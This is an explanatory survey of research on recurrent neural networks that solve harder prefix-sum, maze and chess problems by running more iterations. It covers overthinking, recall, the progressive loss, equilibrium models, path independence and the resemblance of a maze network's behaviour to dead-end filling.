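For the easy-to-hard experiments, Schwarzschild and colleagues built pairs of networks that differ only in whether they reuse weights. The recurrent network is the one described earlier, with one layer before the repeated four-layer block and three after it. The first layer, called the encoder, turns each position of the input into a list of numbers, and the last three, called the output head, turn these lists into an answer. The feed-forward network has a stack of different four-layer blocks in place of the repeated one. If *p* is the encoder, *r* the block and *h* the head, the recurrent network's answer after *m* iterations is

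*h*(*r*ᵐ(*p*(*x*)))

where *r*ᵐ means *r* applied *m* times. Ten iterations give the 44 layers calculated earlier, and 20 iterations give 84.

The block can run any number of times because its output has the same shape as its input. In the prefix-sum networks, that shape is 120 numbers for each bit of the string. Each of the block's four layers has 3 × 120 × 120 = 43,200 weights, so the recurrent network's single block has 172,800. The ten blocks of a 44-layer feed-forward network have 1,728,000. Both networks accept strings of any length because a convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position.

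The number of iterations stays fixed during training. During testing, the head can produce an answer after every iteration, and the researchers use the one from the iteration at which the network is most confident. They found that confidence was a good guide to correctness on all three tasks. For mazes, they average the confidence over all the pixels. If the network gives one pixel a probability of 0.9 of being on the path and another a probability of 0.2, it is 90 per cent confident that the first is on the path and 80 per cent confident that the second is off it. This rule doesn't use the correct answer, so it would also work on problems that nobody has solved.

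### Prefix sums: from 32 bits to 44

Schwarzschild and colleagues trained the prefix-sum networks on 10,000 strings of 32 bits and tested them mainly on strings of 40 and 44 bits. They first compared the two kinds of network on 40-bit strings, with the recurrent networks running for the same number of iterations as in training:

| Effective depth | Iterations of the recurrent network | Recurrent, correct | Feed-forward, correct |
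|---|---|---|---|
| 40 layers | 9 | 25.0% | 22.2% |
| 44 layers | 10 | 31.0% | 24.8% |
| 48 layers | 11 | 35.2% | 22.8% |

The percentages are the share of strings in which the network got every bit right. A network that got the first 38 bits right and guessed the last two would score 25 per cent, so these networks may get most of each string right. Reusing weights helps somewhat at 48 layers, but at 40 layers the difference it makes is smaller than the statistical uncertainty.

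Running the recurrent networks longer makes a much greater difference. Networks trained with ten iterations got more than 90 per cent of the harder strings right when they ran for a few more, up to a maximum of 16.

Making a feed-forward network deeper requires training a new one, so the researchers trained networks with 132, 264 and 528 layers. All of them fitted the 32-bit strings well, but the best accuracy was 53 per cent on 40-bit strings and 27 per cent on 44-bit strings, and the deepest networks achieved neither. The extra layers did help, since shallower feed-forward networks got less than 25 per cent of the 40-bit strings right. But repeating the recurrent network's four layers a few more times helped much more than using even 528 different layers.

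The feed-forward networks were capable of solving the longer strings. When trained and tested on the harder data, both kinds of network got more than 99 per cent of new strings right. The feed-forward networks failed because what they had learned from 32-bit strings did not carry over to longer ones.

Training on prefix sums was unstable, so the researchers averaged only over networks that got every training string right by the end. The averages therefore describe successful training runs, not typical ones. This selection is milder than choosing networks by their performance on long strings, because a network can fit every training string and still fail on harder ones.

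The intermediate answers suggest how the recurrent networks reach the right result. In one example, which the researchers call representative, a network trained with ten iterations ran for 11 iterations on a 40-bit string. Its answers for the early bits settled first, followed by those further along the string, and the last bits settled only in the final iteration. This resembles the ordinary method of going through the string one bit at a time, but the resemblance does not prove that the network uses that method.

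Shorter strings need fewer iterations. Networks trained on 44-bit strings with ten iterations got every 16-bit test string right after four. A method that works through the string at a steady pace would show the same pattern.

### Do extra iterations only let the network see further?

Extra iterations also increase the receptive field, the part of the input that can affect a given output. The improvement might therefore come only from letting distant bits affect the output at the end of the string, rather than from a general method.

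The sizes of the networks rule out the simplest version of this objection. A network running for ten iterations has 44 layers, and with filters three positions wide, these can carry information 44 places each way. The first and last bits are 39 places apart in a 40-bit string and 43 places apart in a 44-bit string, so the network can use the whole string. Yet after ten iterations such networks got only 31 per cent of the 40-bit strings right, and they did better when they ran for longer.

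Schwarzschild and colleagues also compared the recurrent networks with 68-layer feed-forward networks, which have the same receptive field as a recurrent network after 16 iterations. The feed-forward networks were far less accurate, so a large receptive field is not enough to solve the longer strings.

However, distance still affects how many iterations a network needs. Information can cross the string in 44 layers only if every layer moves it a full place, and the learned method may be slower than that. In the 40-bit example, the network settled about 3.6 bits per iteration, although the four layers in each iteration could carry information up to four places. At that pace, a 44-bit string would take just over 12 iterations, so the network would not have finished by the tenth, even though information from every bit could in principle have reached the end by then.

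An experiment with dilated filters supports this. A dilated filter combines three values with gaps between them, so information travels further in each layer without extra weights. With these filters, networks could fit strings of *N* bits using fewer than *N* layers. Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that the receptive field influences which method the network learns, and that the number of steps grows in proportion to length when the filters have no gaps. They suggest that other designs might learn faster methods, such as one whose number of steps grows with the logarithm of the length.

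### Mazes: from 9×9 to 13×13

The size of a maze in these experiments counts both the junctions and the passages between them. Schwarzschild and colleagues explain that a 5×5 maze is built on a 3×3 grid of junctions. A 9×9 maze therefore has 25 junctions, in a 5×5 grid, and a 13×13 maze has 49, in a 7×7 grid. The longest path that could fit grows from 49 cells to 97. There is only one route between any two points, and the network has to mark the pixels on it. If any pixel is wrong, the whole maze counts as a failure.

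The researchers trained on 50,000 small mazes and tested on 10,000 large ones. At equal depth, the recurrent networks again had a modest lead. With 44 layers, they solved 29.7 per cent of the large mazes, compared with 22.5 per cent for the feed-forward networks. Recurrent networks trained with 20 iterations, or 84 layers, solved about half of them. When run for five more iterations, the same networks solved more than 70 per cent.

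Those five iterations can't have helped by enlarging the receptive field. Each cell is two pixels wide, so a 13×13 maze is 26 pixels across, and 25 layers are enough for any pixel to affect any other. The network already had more than three times that many layers. But a path through a maze winds, so it can be several times as long as the maze is wide, and a method that follows the corridors takes time proportional to the path's length.

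Dilated filters made a large difference here too. At 36 layers, they raised the recurrent networks' accuracy on large mazes from 23.0 to 50.5 per cent, and the feed-forward networks' from 17.7 to 26.5 per cent. The recurrent networks' accuracy more than doubled, although Schwarzschild and colleagues call the improvements slight. The result suggests that large mazes are difficult partly because information travels slowly through the networks. This does not explain the gap between the two kinds of network, which widened when both had dilated filters.

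The intermediate answers for one maze show the network narrowing down its solution. After four iterations, it had marked two routes leading away from the red starting square. Over the next few, its confidence rose for the pixels on the correct route and fell for the others. Its answer was exactly right after seven iterations, one more than the six it had trained with.

### Chess: harder puzzles, small gains

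In the chess task, the network receives the positions of the pieces and has to mark the squares where the best move starts and ends. The two squares it scores highest count as its move. The test puzzles have higher Lichess ratings than the training puzzles.

The recurrent networks did better than the feed-forward networks, but extra iterations barely helped. In the plots in *Deep Thinking Systems* (Schwarzschild, 2023), a doctoral dissertation that repeats the study, the recurrent networks' accuracy stayed between about 74 and 75 per cent from 20 to 24 iterations, while the feed-forward networks scored somewhere between 61 and 69 per cent. Most of the advantage was therefore present before the recurrent networks ran longer than in training. They also did better on easy puzzles, getting 92 per cent right, compared with 84 per cent for the feed-forward networks.

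The researchers also tested the recurrent networks on four groups of even harder puzzles. Accuracy fell from about 61 per cent on the easiest of these groups to about 46 per cent on the hardest, so the ratings track difficulty for networks as well as for people. But running the networks for up to 28 iterations changed the accuracy on each group by only about one percentage point.

One explanation is that a puzzle with a high rating doesn't necessarily need more steps. People may fail to solve a puzzle because the winning move looks unnatural, and a network that has rarely seen such a move may get it wrong however long it runs. The data also leave out whether a player may still castle or capture a pawn *en passant*, a special move that depends on the opponent's previous one. Extra iterations can't recover this information if a solution depends on it.

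Alternatively, harder puzzles may need more steps, but the networks may have learned to recognise good moves without searching through possible replies. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because nobody has measured how much computation each puzzle requires. Chess is therefore weak evidence that running longer solves harder problems, though it shows that reusing weights can improve accuracy on a task where size plays no part. The board is only eight squares wide, so every square can affect every other after seven layers.

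### Correct answers that change again

The maze network found the right path after seven iterations and still had it after the eighth. In the ninth, a few pixels changed and the answer was wrong again. This is an early example of overthinking, in which a network loses a correct answer because its recurrent block runs for too long.

Choosing the most confident iteration gives some protection against losing a correct answer in later iterations. If a network answers correctly with high confidence in the seventh iteration and is less confident in the ninth, the seventh answer still counts. The reported accuracies therefore depend both on the network reaching the right answer and on the rule selecting it. On problems of the training size, running for longer lowered accuracy by only a few tenths of a percentage point and never improved it.

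These experiments also added few iterations. The prefix-sum networks ran for at most six more iterations than in training, and the longest test strings, at 48 bits, were only one and a half times as long as the training strings. A method that lost a little accuracy with every iteration could do well over this range and still fail on much longer problems. Schwarzschild reports that the networks did fail to scale to much harder problems, because their behaviour broke down over many iterations, and that he and his colleagues had to change both the architecture and the training to prevent this.

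## Why extra iterations can ruin an answer, and how training prevents it

Overthinking gets much worse over long runs. In *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, Bansal, Schwarzschild and colleagues ran similar recurrent networks for many more iterations and found that accuracy often rose to a peak and then collapsed. This happened even on problems easier than those in training. Networks trained on 32-bit strings solved 24-bit strings in fewer iterations than they had used in training, but their answers became wrong when they kept running.

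Transformers that repeat a block of layers can also overthink. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026), such models solved harder tasks when they ran for longer, but the correct answer's lead in score over other answers peaked and then declined.

### How an answer gets lost

In the original network, the answer after *m* iterations is *h*(*r*ᵐ(*p*(*x*))). The problem *x* enters only once, through the encoder *p*. After that, the block *r* works from its own previous output, which must hold both the problem and the partial solution. Bansal and colleagues suggest that training leaves small imperfections in the block, so every iteration loses or distorts some information. If each iteration kept 99.9 per cent of the information, 97 per cent would be left after 30 iterations but only 37 per cent after 1,000.

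The numbers in the internal state can also grow without limit. Bansal and colleagues measured how much the state changed from one iteration to the next as networks solved 13×13 mazes. In the original networks, the changes grew rapidly instead of shrinking towards zero.

In *Rethinking Deep Thinking*, Bear, Prügel-Bennett and Hare (2024) trace such growth to the spectral norm of each layer, the largest factor by which its weights can stretch a list of numbers. They found that it was typically above 1 in 30 trained prefix-sum networks, which allows the state to grow at every iteration. If the state grew by 5 per cent per iteration, it would be about 4 times as large after 30 iterations, which does little harm, but more than 10²⁰ times as large after 1,000. After about 1,800 iterations, the numbers would be too large for the usual 32-bit format.

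Ordinary training does not discourage either failure, because it measures the error only after *m* iterations. A block that ruins the answer at iteration *m* + 1 has the same training error as one that keeps it forever.

### Recall: a copy of the problem at every iteration

The first remedy is to give the block the original problem each time it runs:

φₙ = *r*([φₙ₋₁, *x*]), starting from φ₀ = *p*(*x*)

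The brackets mean that the network places the state and the problem side by side. An extra convolutional layer then returns the combined list to the usual shape, so each iteration has five layers instead of four. Bansal and colleagues call this recall. The block can use the copy of the problem to restore anything lost from the state.

Recall does not limit growth directly. The networks in which Bear and colleagues measured spectral norms above 1 already had it.

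### The progressive loss, step by step

The second remedy changes the training objective. Bansal and colleagues set a maximum number of iterations, *m*, which was 30 in their main experiments, and a weight α between 0 and 1. For each batch of examples, the algorithm does the following:

1. Choose *n* at random from 0 to *m* − 1, and *k* at random from 1 to *m* − *n*.
2. Run the block for *n* iterations without recording what is needed to compute gradients.
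3. Run it for *k* more iterations, this time with gradients, and measure the error of the answer. This is the progressive loss, L_prog.
4. Start again from the problem, run all *m* iterations with gradients, and measure the error, L_max.
5. Combine the two as L = (1 − α)L_max + αL_prog.
6. Compute the gradient of L and update the weights.

Suppose *n* is 12 and *k* is 5. The network produces an answer after 17 iterations, but the gradient covers only the last five. The update treats the state after 12 iterations as fixed and changes the weights so that five more iterations improve on it. It therefore doesn't train the network to use the first 12 iterations to set up an answer at iteration 17.

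Bansal and colleagues give two reasons for this design. The network trains on partial solutions, including any errors they contain, and it can't learn behaviour tied to a particular iteration, because it has no information about how many have already run. However, *n* + *k* is never more than *m*, so training never goes past iteration 30, and any stability beyond that point is a form of generalisation.

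The researchers used a coarse search to set α to 1 for prefix sums, 0.5 for chess and 0.01 for mazes. A value of 1 removes the full run from the objective.

### What each change contributes

To make the comparison fair, Bansal and colleagues retrained the original design with 30 iterations and more numbers per position than before, 400 instead of 120 for prefix sums. They trained on 32-bit strings, 9×9 mazes and the 600,000 easiest chess puzzles. The table gives the average accuracy at the best iteration, with the next 100,000 puzzles as the chess test:

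| Network | 48-bit strings | 512-bit strings | 59×59 mazes | Harder chess puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 27.2% | 0% | 0% | 61.2% |
| Recurrent | 94.6% | 0% | 0% | 78.8% |
| Recurrent, progressive loss | 97.7% | 11.3% | 0% | 82.3% |
| Recurrent, recall | 99.97% | 96.2% | 82.7% | 82.1% |
| Recurrent, both | 99.96% | 97.1% | 97.3% | 82.7% |

These averages leave out networks that got less than 99 per cent of their training examples right. This cutoff excluded about half of the chess networks and one in five of the maze networks with recall, so a typical training run is less reliable than the table suggests.

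Networks succeed on the longest strings and largest mazes only with recall. When recall is used, adding the progressive loss hardly changes accuracy on 512-bit strings, but accuracy peaks at iteration 237 instead of 466. On mazes, the progressive loss raises average accuracy from 83 to 97 per cent. It also reduces the reported spread between runs from 15 percentage points to 0.7, so much of its benefit may come from preventing bad runs.

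On chess, either change alone gives most of the four-point gain. Using both matters for stability, because every other recurrent version lost accuracy sharply after about 70 iterations. Even the best networks seemed to reach a limit on much harder puzzles.

Bansal and colleagues then tested the networks on 201×201 mazes, using 2,000 iterations. The networks solved 74 of 100, with a single wrong pixel counting as a failure. Of the 26 unsolved mazes, 20 had one wrong pixel and the other six had no more than seven. Each maze has 166,464 pixels (408×408), including the three-pixel border that Schwarzschild describes.

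They also show a solved 801×801 maze, which took 20,000 iterations according to their main text but 10,000 according to their appendix. The larger number is probably right, since 20,000 iterations of five layers, plus the four layers outside the block, add up to the 100,004 layers they report.

### Which part of the progressive loss matters

The progressive loss varies the number of iterations and cuts off gradients. To test the effect of the random starting point, Bansal and colleagues fixed *n* at 0, so the network always began from the problem and gradients passed through every iteration. Accuracy on 512-bit strings fell from 97.1 to 90.3 per cent, although the ranges they report for the two averages overlap.

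Fixing *n* has a side effect that could explain the drop. With *n* fixed at 0, one update in six trains the network to answer after five iterations or fewer. The network can't do this, because information has by then passed through at most 29 layers and cannot have crossed the 31 places from the first bit of the string to the last. When *n* is random, fewer than one update in 50 trains the network to answer this early.

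Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse*. They trained small looped transformers, which apply the same layers repeatedly, to follow the rules of a simple machine through a series of 32 symbols. Models that always trained with 32 iterations, and only on the last answer, were right every time at iteration 32, but their accuracy fell to 61 per cent at iteration 33 and 22 per cent at iteration 64.

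Models that always trained with 36 iterations got 30 per cent right at iteration 64, but varying the number between 32 and 40 during training raised this to 86 per cent. Zhou and colleagues then adapted the progressive loss, which cuts off gradients partway back, and compared it with a version that stopped at the same random iterations but let gradients pass all the way back. With the gradients cut off, only one of three models learned the task, and its accuracy fell to 27 per cent by iteration 96. All three learned it with full gradients, and they still got 98 per cent right at iteration 64.

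This experiment used a different architecture and task, with three models per method, so cutting off gradients may still help maze networks. But there is better evidence for varying the number of iterations.

Which answers were scored also mattered. Zhou and colleagues trained some models on one randomly chosen position in each series, instead of always the last. The answer at an early position is ready long before the final iteration, so this training directly rewards the model for keeping it. At iteration 64, these models still got 99.8 per cent of the answers at the last position right.

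### Erasing the state, changing the problem and swapping mazes

If a network with recall has learned to move towards the solution from wherever it is, it should recover when someone disturbs its state. Bansal and colleagues tested this on 13×13 mazes. They added random noise to the state after the first iteration, replaced it with zeros, or let the network work on one maze for 50 iterations and then gave it a different one. The table shows the average number of iterations needed to solve a maze, with the accuracy in brackets:

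| Network | Undisturbed | Noise | Zeros | State from another maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 23.5 (100%) | 35.7 (100%) | 35.0 (96%) | 33.9 (97%) |
| Recall and progressive loss | 22.1 (100%) | 25.1 (100%) | 22.5 (100%) | 28.8 (100%) |

Networks without recall solved none of the mazes after any of these changes. They could not have succeeded when their state was replaced with zeros or another maze's state, because the state was their only record of the problem. The noise was a fairer test, since it might have left some of that record intact.

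The networks with recall also recovered when the researchers erased the state after 50 iterations, by which point the maze was already solved, and when they moved the end of the maze two steps closer to the start. In another test, they flipped one bit of a 48-bit string after the network had found the answer. The time needed to correct the output fell linearly as the flipped bit moved towards the end of the string, as we would expect if corrections travel from the flipped bit to the end of the string at a steady speed.

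Even a network that recovers from disturbances may need to keep updating a part of its state after that part's answer is right. Zhou and colleagues tested a published maze network that had been trained to avoid overthinking. Once it solved a maze, its solution always stayed correct. The network solved none of 32 mazes when they froze each pixel's state as soon as its answer appeared, but it solved all 32 when they waited four more iterations before freezing it. After its own answer appears, a pixel's state apparently continues to develop information that other pixels need.

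### Equilibrium models

A network that settles has reached a fixed point, a state that another iteration leaves unchanged. Equilibrium models make this the aim of the computation. For a problem *x*, they look for a state *z*\* such that

*z*\* = *f*(*x*, *z*\*)

and read the answer from it. Because *f* receives *x* each time, recall is part of the definition.

*Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation* (Anil, Pokle and colleagues, 2022) describes several ways to find *z*\* and to train the weights. The simplest way to find *z*\* is to apply *f* repeatedly, as the maze networks do. A root-finding method, such as Broyden's method or Anderson acceleration, uses earlier attempts to choose the next state and may reach *z*\* sooner.

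To train the weights, we can compute gradients through all the iterations, but this requires storing every intermediate state. Implicit differentiation needs only the final state. If a weight *w* changes slightly, *z*\* must change in a way that keeps the equation true, which gives

d*z*\*/d*w* = (*I* − ∂*f*/∂*z*\*)⁻¹ ∂*f*/∂*w*

where *I* is the identity matrix. Take a single number as the state, and let *f* = *wz* + *x*, with *w* = 0.5 and *x* = 1. The fixed point is 2. Here ∂*f*/∂*w* is 2 and ∂*f*/∂*z* is 0.5, so the gradient is 2/(1 − 0.5) = 4. Some methods avoid the expensive matrix inverse by replacing it with the identity, which in this example gives 2 instead of 4. The size is wrong but the direction is right.

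### Path independence

A computation is path independent if it ends in the same way whatever state it starts from. The rule *z* → (*z* + 1)/2 has this property. Starting from 0, it gives 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on. Starting from 5, it gives 3, 2, 1.5 and so on. Both sequences approach 1. The rule *z* → *z* + 1 is not path independent, because its result always depends on the starting value and the number of steps.

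Path independence would protect a network from overthinking caused by accumulated errors. An error at iteration 100 only changes the starting state for the remaining iterations, and a path-independent network reaches the same final state from any start. Anil and colleagues therefore proposed that, among networks that fit their training data, path-independent ones make better use of extra iterations.

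Their measure of path independence resembles the maze-swapping test. They run the network on problem A from a state of zeros and record its final state. They then run it on A again, starting from the final state for problem B. The asymptotic alignment score is the average cosine similarity between the two final states for the same problem. Cosine similarity is 1 if the states point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular.

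One network with a score of 1.00 solved every 13×13 maze, while another with a score of 0.32 solved 87 per cent. The researchers then searched for starting states that would make each network give wrong answers. They found states that reduced the second network's accuracy to zero, but none that affected the first.

They also trained groups of 12 prefix-sum networks with different methods and settings, then tested them on strings of 16 to 256 bits with up to 512 solver iterations. Networks with higher alignment scores were much more accurate. They found similar correlations on mazes, blurred digits and two numerical tasks.

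Since a third factor could produce this correlation, they also changed path independence deliberately. They retrained 12 networks, starting about half of the examples from random noise instead of zeros. In another version, they varied the number of iterations at random. Both changes raised the alignment scores and the accuracy. Penalising networks for reaching similar states from different starting points lowered both.

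The penalty is weaker evidence than the other two changes, because it might damage a network in other ways. Starting from random noise is the most convincing test, because it doesn't make the training problems harder or change the number of iterations. Some of these networks trained with only six iterations and did poorly when tested with six, even on strings of the training length. When they ran for many more iterations, they got every 32-bit string and nearly every 64-bit string right.

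Path independence can help to detect mistakes, although it doesn't guarantee a correct answer, because a network could reach the same wrong answer from every starting state. Anil and colleagues found that, on individual strings, high alignment usually went with a correct answer, so anyone can check a doubtful answer by running the network again from another state. When a generally path-independent network failed this check, it was nearly always because its state had diverged. Path independence doesn't require a fixed point, since some accurate networks end in a small cycle of states.

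### Making a single fixed point certain

Networks with recall and the progressive loss usually settle, but nothing in their design forces them to. Bear and colleagues built a network that has to settle, by making its block a contraction. This means that one iteration always brings two states for the same problem closer together:

‖*r*(φ, *x*) − *r*(φ′, *x*)‖ ≤ *K*‖φ − φ′‖, with *K* less than 1

If a block brings any two states closer together by at least a fixed factor, repeating it leads to one fixed point from every starting state, by the Banach fixed-point theorem. To give the block this property, the weights of each layer are divided by slightly more than the layer's spectral norm, except in the layer that handles the copy of the problem. That layer can be left unrestricted because it adds the same amount to both states and so does not affect the distance between them.

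The block's skip connections also have to change, because adding a layer's output *B*(φ) to its input φ can increase distances even if *B* shrinks them. Bear and colleagues instead use a weighted average, (1 − γ)φ + γ*B*(φ), where γ is a learned weight between 0 and 1.

*K* should be only just below 1, because distant parts of the problem need many iterations to influence each other. In a 512-bit string, information from the first bit takes more than 100 iterations to reach the last. If *K* were 0.9, less than 0.003 per cent of the first bit's effect could remain after 100 iterations, compared with up to 37 per cent if *K* were 0.99.

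The constraint made small networks far more reliable. Bear and colleagues trained 30 networks with the constraint and 30 with ordinary recall, all on 32-bit strings and with 32 numbers per position instead of 400. With the constraint, 28 networks got more than 90 per cent of 512-bit strings right. Only two of the networks with ordinary recall did, although they had trained with the progressive loss. So recall and the progressive loss, the two changes that Bansal and colleagues made, were not enough without a large network.

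The constrained networks did no better than ordinary ones on chess. The constraint guarantees that a network settles on an answer, but the answer can still be wrong. When Bear and colleagues trained these networks on 9×9 mazes, the networks often learned trivial solutions that failed on larger mazes, so the researchers trained them on 17×17 mazes instead.

In *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals*, Li, Muhtar and colleagues (2026) built a model in which the size of each step depends on the new result. They first measured overthinking in a Tiny Recursive Model, a small network that alternates between updating a working state and updating its answer. On very hard Sudoku puzzles, its accuracy fell from 62.2 to 58.1 per cent as its effective depth rose from 468 to 1,872 layers. Of the puzzles that both models had solved, the Tiny Recursive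 Model went from a right answer to a wrong one on 19.7 per cent within 36 further updates.

Their remedy, called InfiLoop, treats the block's output *z*ₜ as a proposal and moves the state only part of the way towards it:

*h*ₜ = *h*ₜ₋₁ + γₜ(*z*ₜ − *h*ₜ₋₁)

The network computes a score for each proposal, and γₜ is larger when the new score is high compared with the earlier ones, whose influence fades over time. If the old state has an accumulated weight of 9 and the new proposal has a weight of 1, then γₜ is 0.1 and the state moves a tenth of the way toward the proposal.

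InfiLoop reached 90.9 per cent at 1,872 layers and kept every puzzle in that comparison solved. The unmodified model in this test was fairly weak, since Li and colleagues got 73.6 per cent from the same design with its published training recipe. The test puzzles were also the same kind as the training puzzles, so these results are more about whether long runs stay stable than about solving harder problems.

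### DART: training with a critic

*DART* (Tran, Phung and colleagues, 2026) also attributes part of the problem to the usual training target. As mazes grow, the number of plausible wrong paths rises rapidly, but training rewards only an exact match with the correct path. DART adds a second network, called a critic, that takes a problem and a proposed solution and scores the solution.

The critic learns to give higher scores to softened versions of the correct solution than to the main network's outputs. To make a softened version, DART adds random noise to the correct answer at each position and turns the result into probabilities. Suppose the correct values for "off the path" and "on the path" are 0 and 1. Noise might change them to 0.2 and 0.9, which become probabilities of 33 and 67 per cent. The noise is never larger than 0.5, so the correct option always has the higher probability.

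The main network then trains on its ordinary error plus a term that rewards a high score from the critic. The researchers alternate between updating the two networks and discard the critic after training. On chess, this makes training take 77 per cent longer but adds almost no time to testing.

All the maze and chess networks in the study have recall. Tran and colleagues compared DART with ordinary training, the progressive loss and two simpler ways of softening the target. Label smoothing spreads some probability evenly over all the options, and the other method uses DART's noisy targets without a critic. The mazes were 31×31, after training on 9×9, and the chess puzzles were harder than those in training:

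| Training method | Mazes, after 300 iterations | Chess, best iteration | Chess, after 50 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.9% | 80.8% | 0.9% |
| Progressive loss | 75.0% | 83.5% | 83.5% |
| Label smoothing | 98.2% | 79.3% | 0.1% |
| Noisy targets, no critic | 59.6% | 82.2% | 79.3% |
| DART | 99.9% | 84.8% | 11.1% |
| DART and progressive loss | 98.7% | 83.6% | 83.5% |

DART did best on mazes, but the evidence is weaker than the averages suggest. One ordinary run solved almost every maze, while another stayed near 48 per cent. Those two runs alone would produce the reported average and spread. Label smoothing, which needs no second network, came within two points of DART. The progressive loss also did much worse here than in the experiments of Bansal and colleagues, where networks with recall solved 97 per cent of 59×59 mazes. A difference in architecture may partly explain this,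 since Tran and colleagues used a block with two convolutional layers instead of four.

On chess, DART did not prevent overthinking. Its accuracy reached the highest peak, at iteration 31, but it lost most of its correct answers by iteration 50. Accuracy fell far less with noisy targets and no critic, so the stability of chess answers does not come from the critic. Adding the progressive loss to DART prevented overthinking, but the result was then almost identical to that of the progressive loss alone.

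Tran and colleagues also tested a small version of the Tiny Recursive Model on Sudoku. They trained it on grids with 20 per cent of the cells hidden and tested it on grids with more hidden. With half the cells hidden, DART raised accuracy from 32.4 to 38.0 per cent at a depth of 56. Doubling the depth from 42 to 84 made little difference, adding 0.3 points with ordinary training and 1.0 with DART. The researchers think that puzzles like these require a network to check a guess and go back if it was wrong, and that DART makes the computation steadier without adding that ability.

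## Testing whether a maze solver has learned an algorithm

A network that solves larger mazes than it trained on may have learned a general method, but mazes can differ in ways other than size. In *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024) varied size and two other features. They tested two published networks, each with about 780,000 weights. DT-Net is Bansal and colleagues' recurrent network with recall, trained with the progressive loss, and PI-Net is an equilibrium network that Anil and colleagues trained for path independence.

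Both networks had trained on the same 50,000 9×9 mazes. Schwarzschild explains that the generator joins the junctions with a spanning tree, a set of passages that connects them all without loops, so each maze has only one route. He describes the start and end cells only as random, but Knutson and colleagues report that the start is always a dead end, with a single open neighbour.

### Larger mazes, other starts and loops

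Knutson and colleagues first confirmed the earlier success on larger mazes. They used 100 mazes at each of ten sizes, from 9×9 to 99×99, and counted a maze as solved only if the network gave a valid route of the shortest possible length. With 3,000 iterations, DT-Net solved every maze, including the 99×99 mazes, which have 2,500 junctions compared with 25 in a training maze. A perfect score on 100 mazes is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3 per cent. PI-Net was nearly perfect on the smaller mazes and got worse beyond 59×59. Running either network for longer never lowered its accuracy.

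PI-Net's solver, Broyden's method, has a setting that limits how many earlier states it can use to choose the next one, and the network's results depend on this limit. With a limit of 40, which seems to be the original value, PI-Net failed on every 49×49 maze. Knutson and colleagues raised the limit to 1,000 for their tests.

They then allowed the start to be any cell except the goal and the cells next to it. On 9×9 mazes, accuracy fell from 100 to 72 per cent for DT-Net and from 100 to 94 per cent for PI-Net. These averages include dead-end starts, which both networks handle well, so accuracy on the other starts must be lower. Accuracy was lower for starts with more open neighbours, and more iterations did not help.

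Many of the mistakes were in or next to the start cell, although some answers were missing long stretches of the route. The failure rate stayed about the same in larger mazes. That suggests a problem near the start, since errors that built up along the route would have been more common in longer routes.

To create loops, the researchers opened each wall between neighbouring junctions with a fixed probability. A 9×9 maze has 40 places where a passage could join two junctions, and the spanning tree uses 24 of them. Opening any of the other 16 creates a loop, so if each wall has a 10 per cent chance of being opened, about four mazes in five have at least one loop. The accuracy of both networks dropped rapidly as this probability rose. Running DT-Net for more than 30 iterations did not change its answers.

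Loops also change the task. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, which describes 2023 work at the research organisation FAR AI, points out that a maze without loops has only one path to the goal, so the network only has to find it. With loops, a solver has to compare routes to find the shortest. *Lattice Deduction Transformers (2026)* shows that this can be difficult even for an accurate model. Its model gave 33 wrong answers in 6,000 attempts at mazes with several routes, and 31 of them were unbroken paths to the goal that were longer than necessary.

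### Dead-end filling

DT-Net's mistakes on mazes with loops resemble those of a simple method called dead-end filling. In each round, this method fills in every open cell that has only one open neighbour, except the start and the goal. It stops when no such cells remain, and the cells still open are its answer.

Here is a small maze with nine junctions, where lines show the open passages. The start is A and the goal is I.

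```
A - B - C
    |   |
D - E   F
    |
G - H - I
```

In the first round, the method fills D, F and G. That leaves C with only one open neighbour, B, so the second round fills C. Every remaining cell except the start and the goal now has two open neighbours, and the solution is the path A, B, E, H, I.

Suppose we now open the wall between E and F:

```
A - B - C
    |   |
D - E - F
    |
G - H - I
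```

The method still fills D and G, but F now has two open neighbours, C and E. B, C, F and E form a ring in which every cell has at least two open neighbours, so none of them ever becomes a dead end. The method stops with C and F still in its answer, although the shortest route does not use them. It would also leave in a loop at the far end of a side passage, along with the passage leading to it. Dead-end filling therefore gives the right answer only when a maze has no loops. If each of the 16 walls in a 9×9 maze has a 10 per cent chance of opening, about 19 per cent of mazes have no loops.

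A recurrent convolutional network could plausibly learn this method, because the rule uses information only from a cell's neighbours and is the same at every position and in every round. The method would also explain why larger mazes take more iterations, since the number of rounds depends on the length of the longest side branch.

### How closely the network matches the method

Knutson and colleagues ran dead-end filling on 143,000 mazes of various sizes, with and without loops, and compared its answers with DT-Net's. The two gave identical answers on 98.8 per cent of the mazes, including some that both got wrong.

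The best evidence that DT-Net does something very like dead-end filling comes from mazes with a few loops. A network could get these wrong in many ways, so such close agreement between the two would otherwise be hard to explain. Agreement on mazes without loops is not very informative, since there is only one correct answer and any good solver would give it. Mazes with very many loops are also a weak test, because they have few dead ends and dead-end filling leaves nearly the whole maze in its answer.

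PI-Net's answers rarely matched those of dead-end filling exactly. They usually looked similar but with some segments missing, especially in mazes that were large or had many loops. Knutson and colleagues take this as a sign that PI-Net learned a less accurate version of the same method.

The failures at unusual start cells are evidence against this interpretation. Dead-end filling never fills the start, so it works however many open neighbours the start has. If we move the start of the first maze from A to B, the method fills A, D, F and G, then C, and correctly leaves B, E, H and I. Dead-end filling would solve all the 9×9 mazes without loops on which DT-Net scored 72 per cent. Knutson and colleagues therefore limit their claim to mazes where the start is a dead end.

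One possible explanation is that the network learned to mark any open cell next to the start as part of the route. This was correct in every training maze, because the route had to go through the start's only open neighbour. With the start at B, this rule would wrongly mark A and C. It would explain mistakes beside the start, but not answers that lack long stretches of the route. Knutson and colleagues did not test this explanation.

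### Training on mazes with loops

The obvious remedy is to include loops in the training data. Knutson and colleagues trained new networks on 9×9 mazes, opening walls with probabilities from 0 to 99 per cent. They reused DT-Net's design but replaced PI-Net with a simpler equilibrium network, IT-Net, because they had trouble adapting PI-Net's code for training. For comparison, they trained a 30-layer feed-forward network. They tried many training settings for each design and reported the best.

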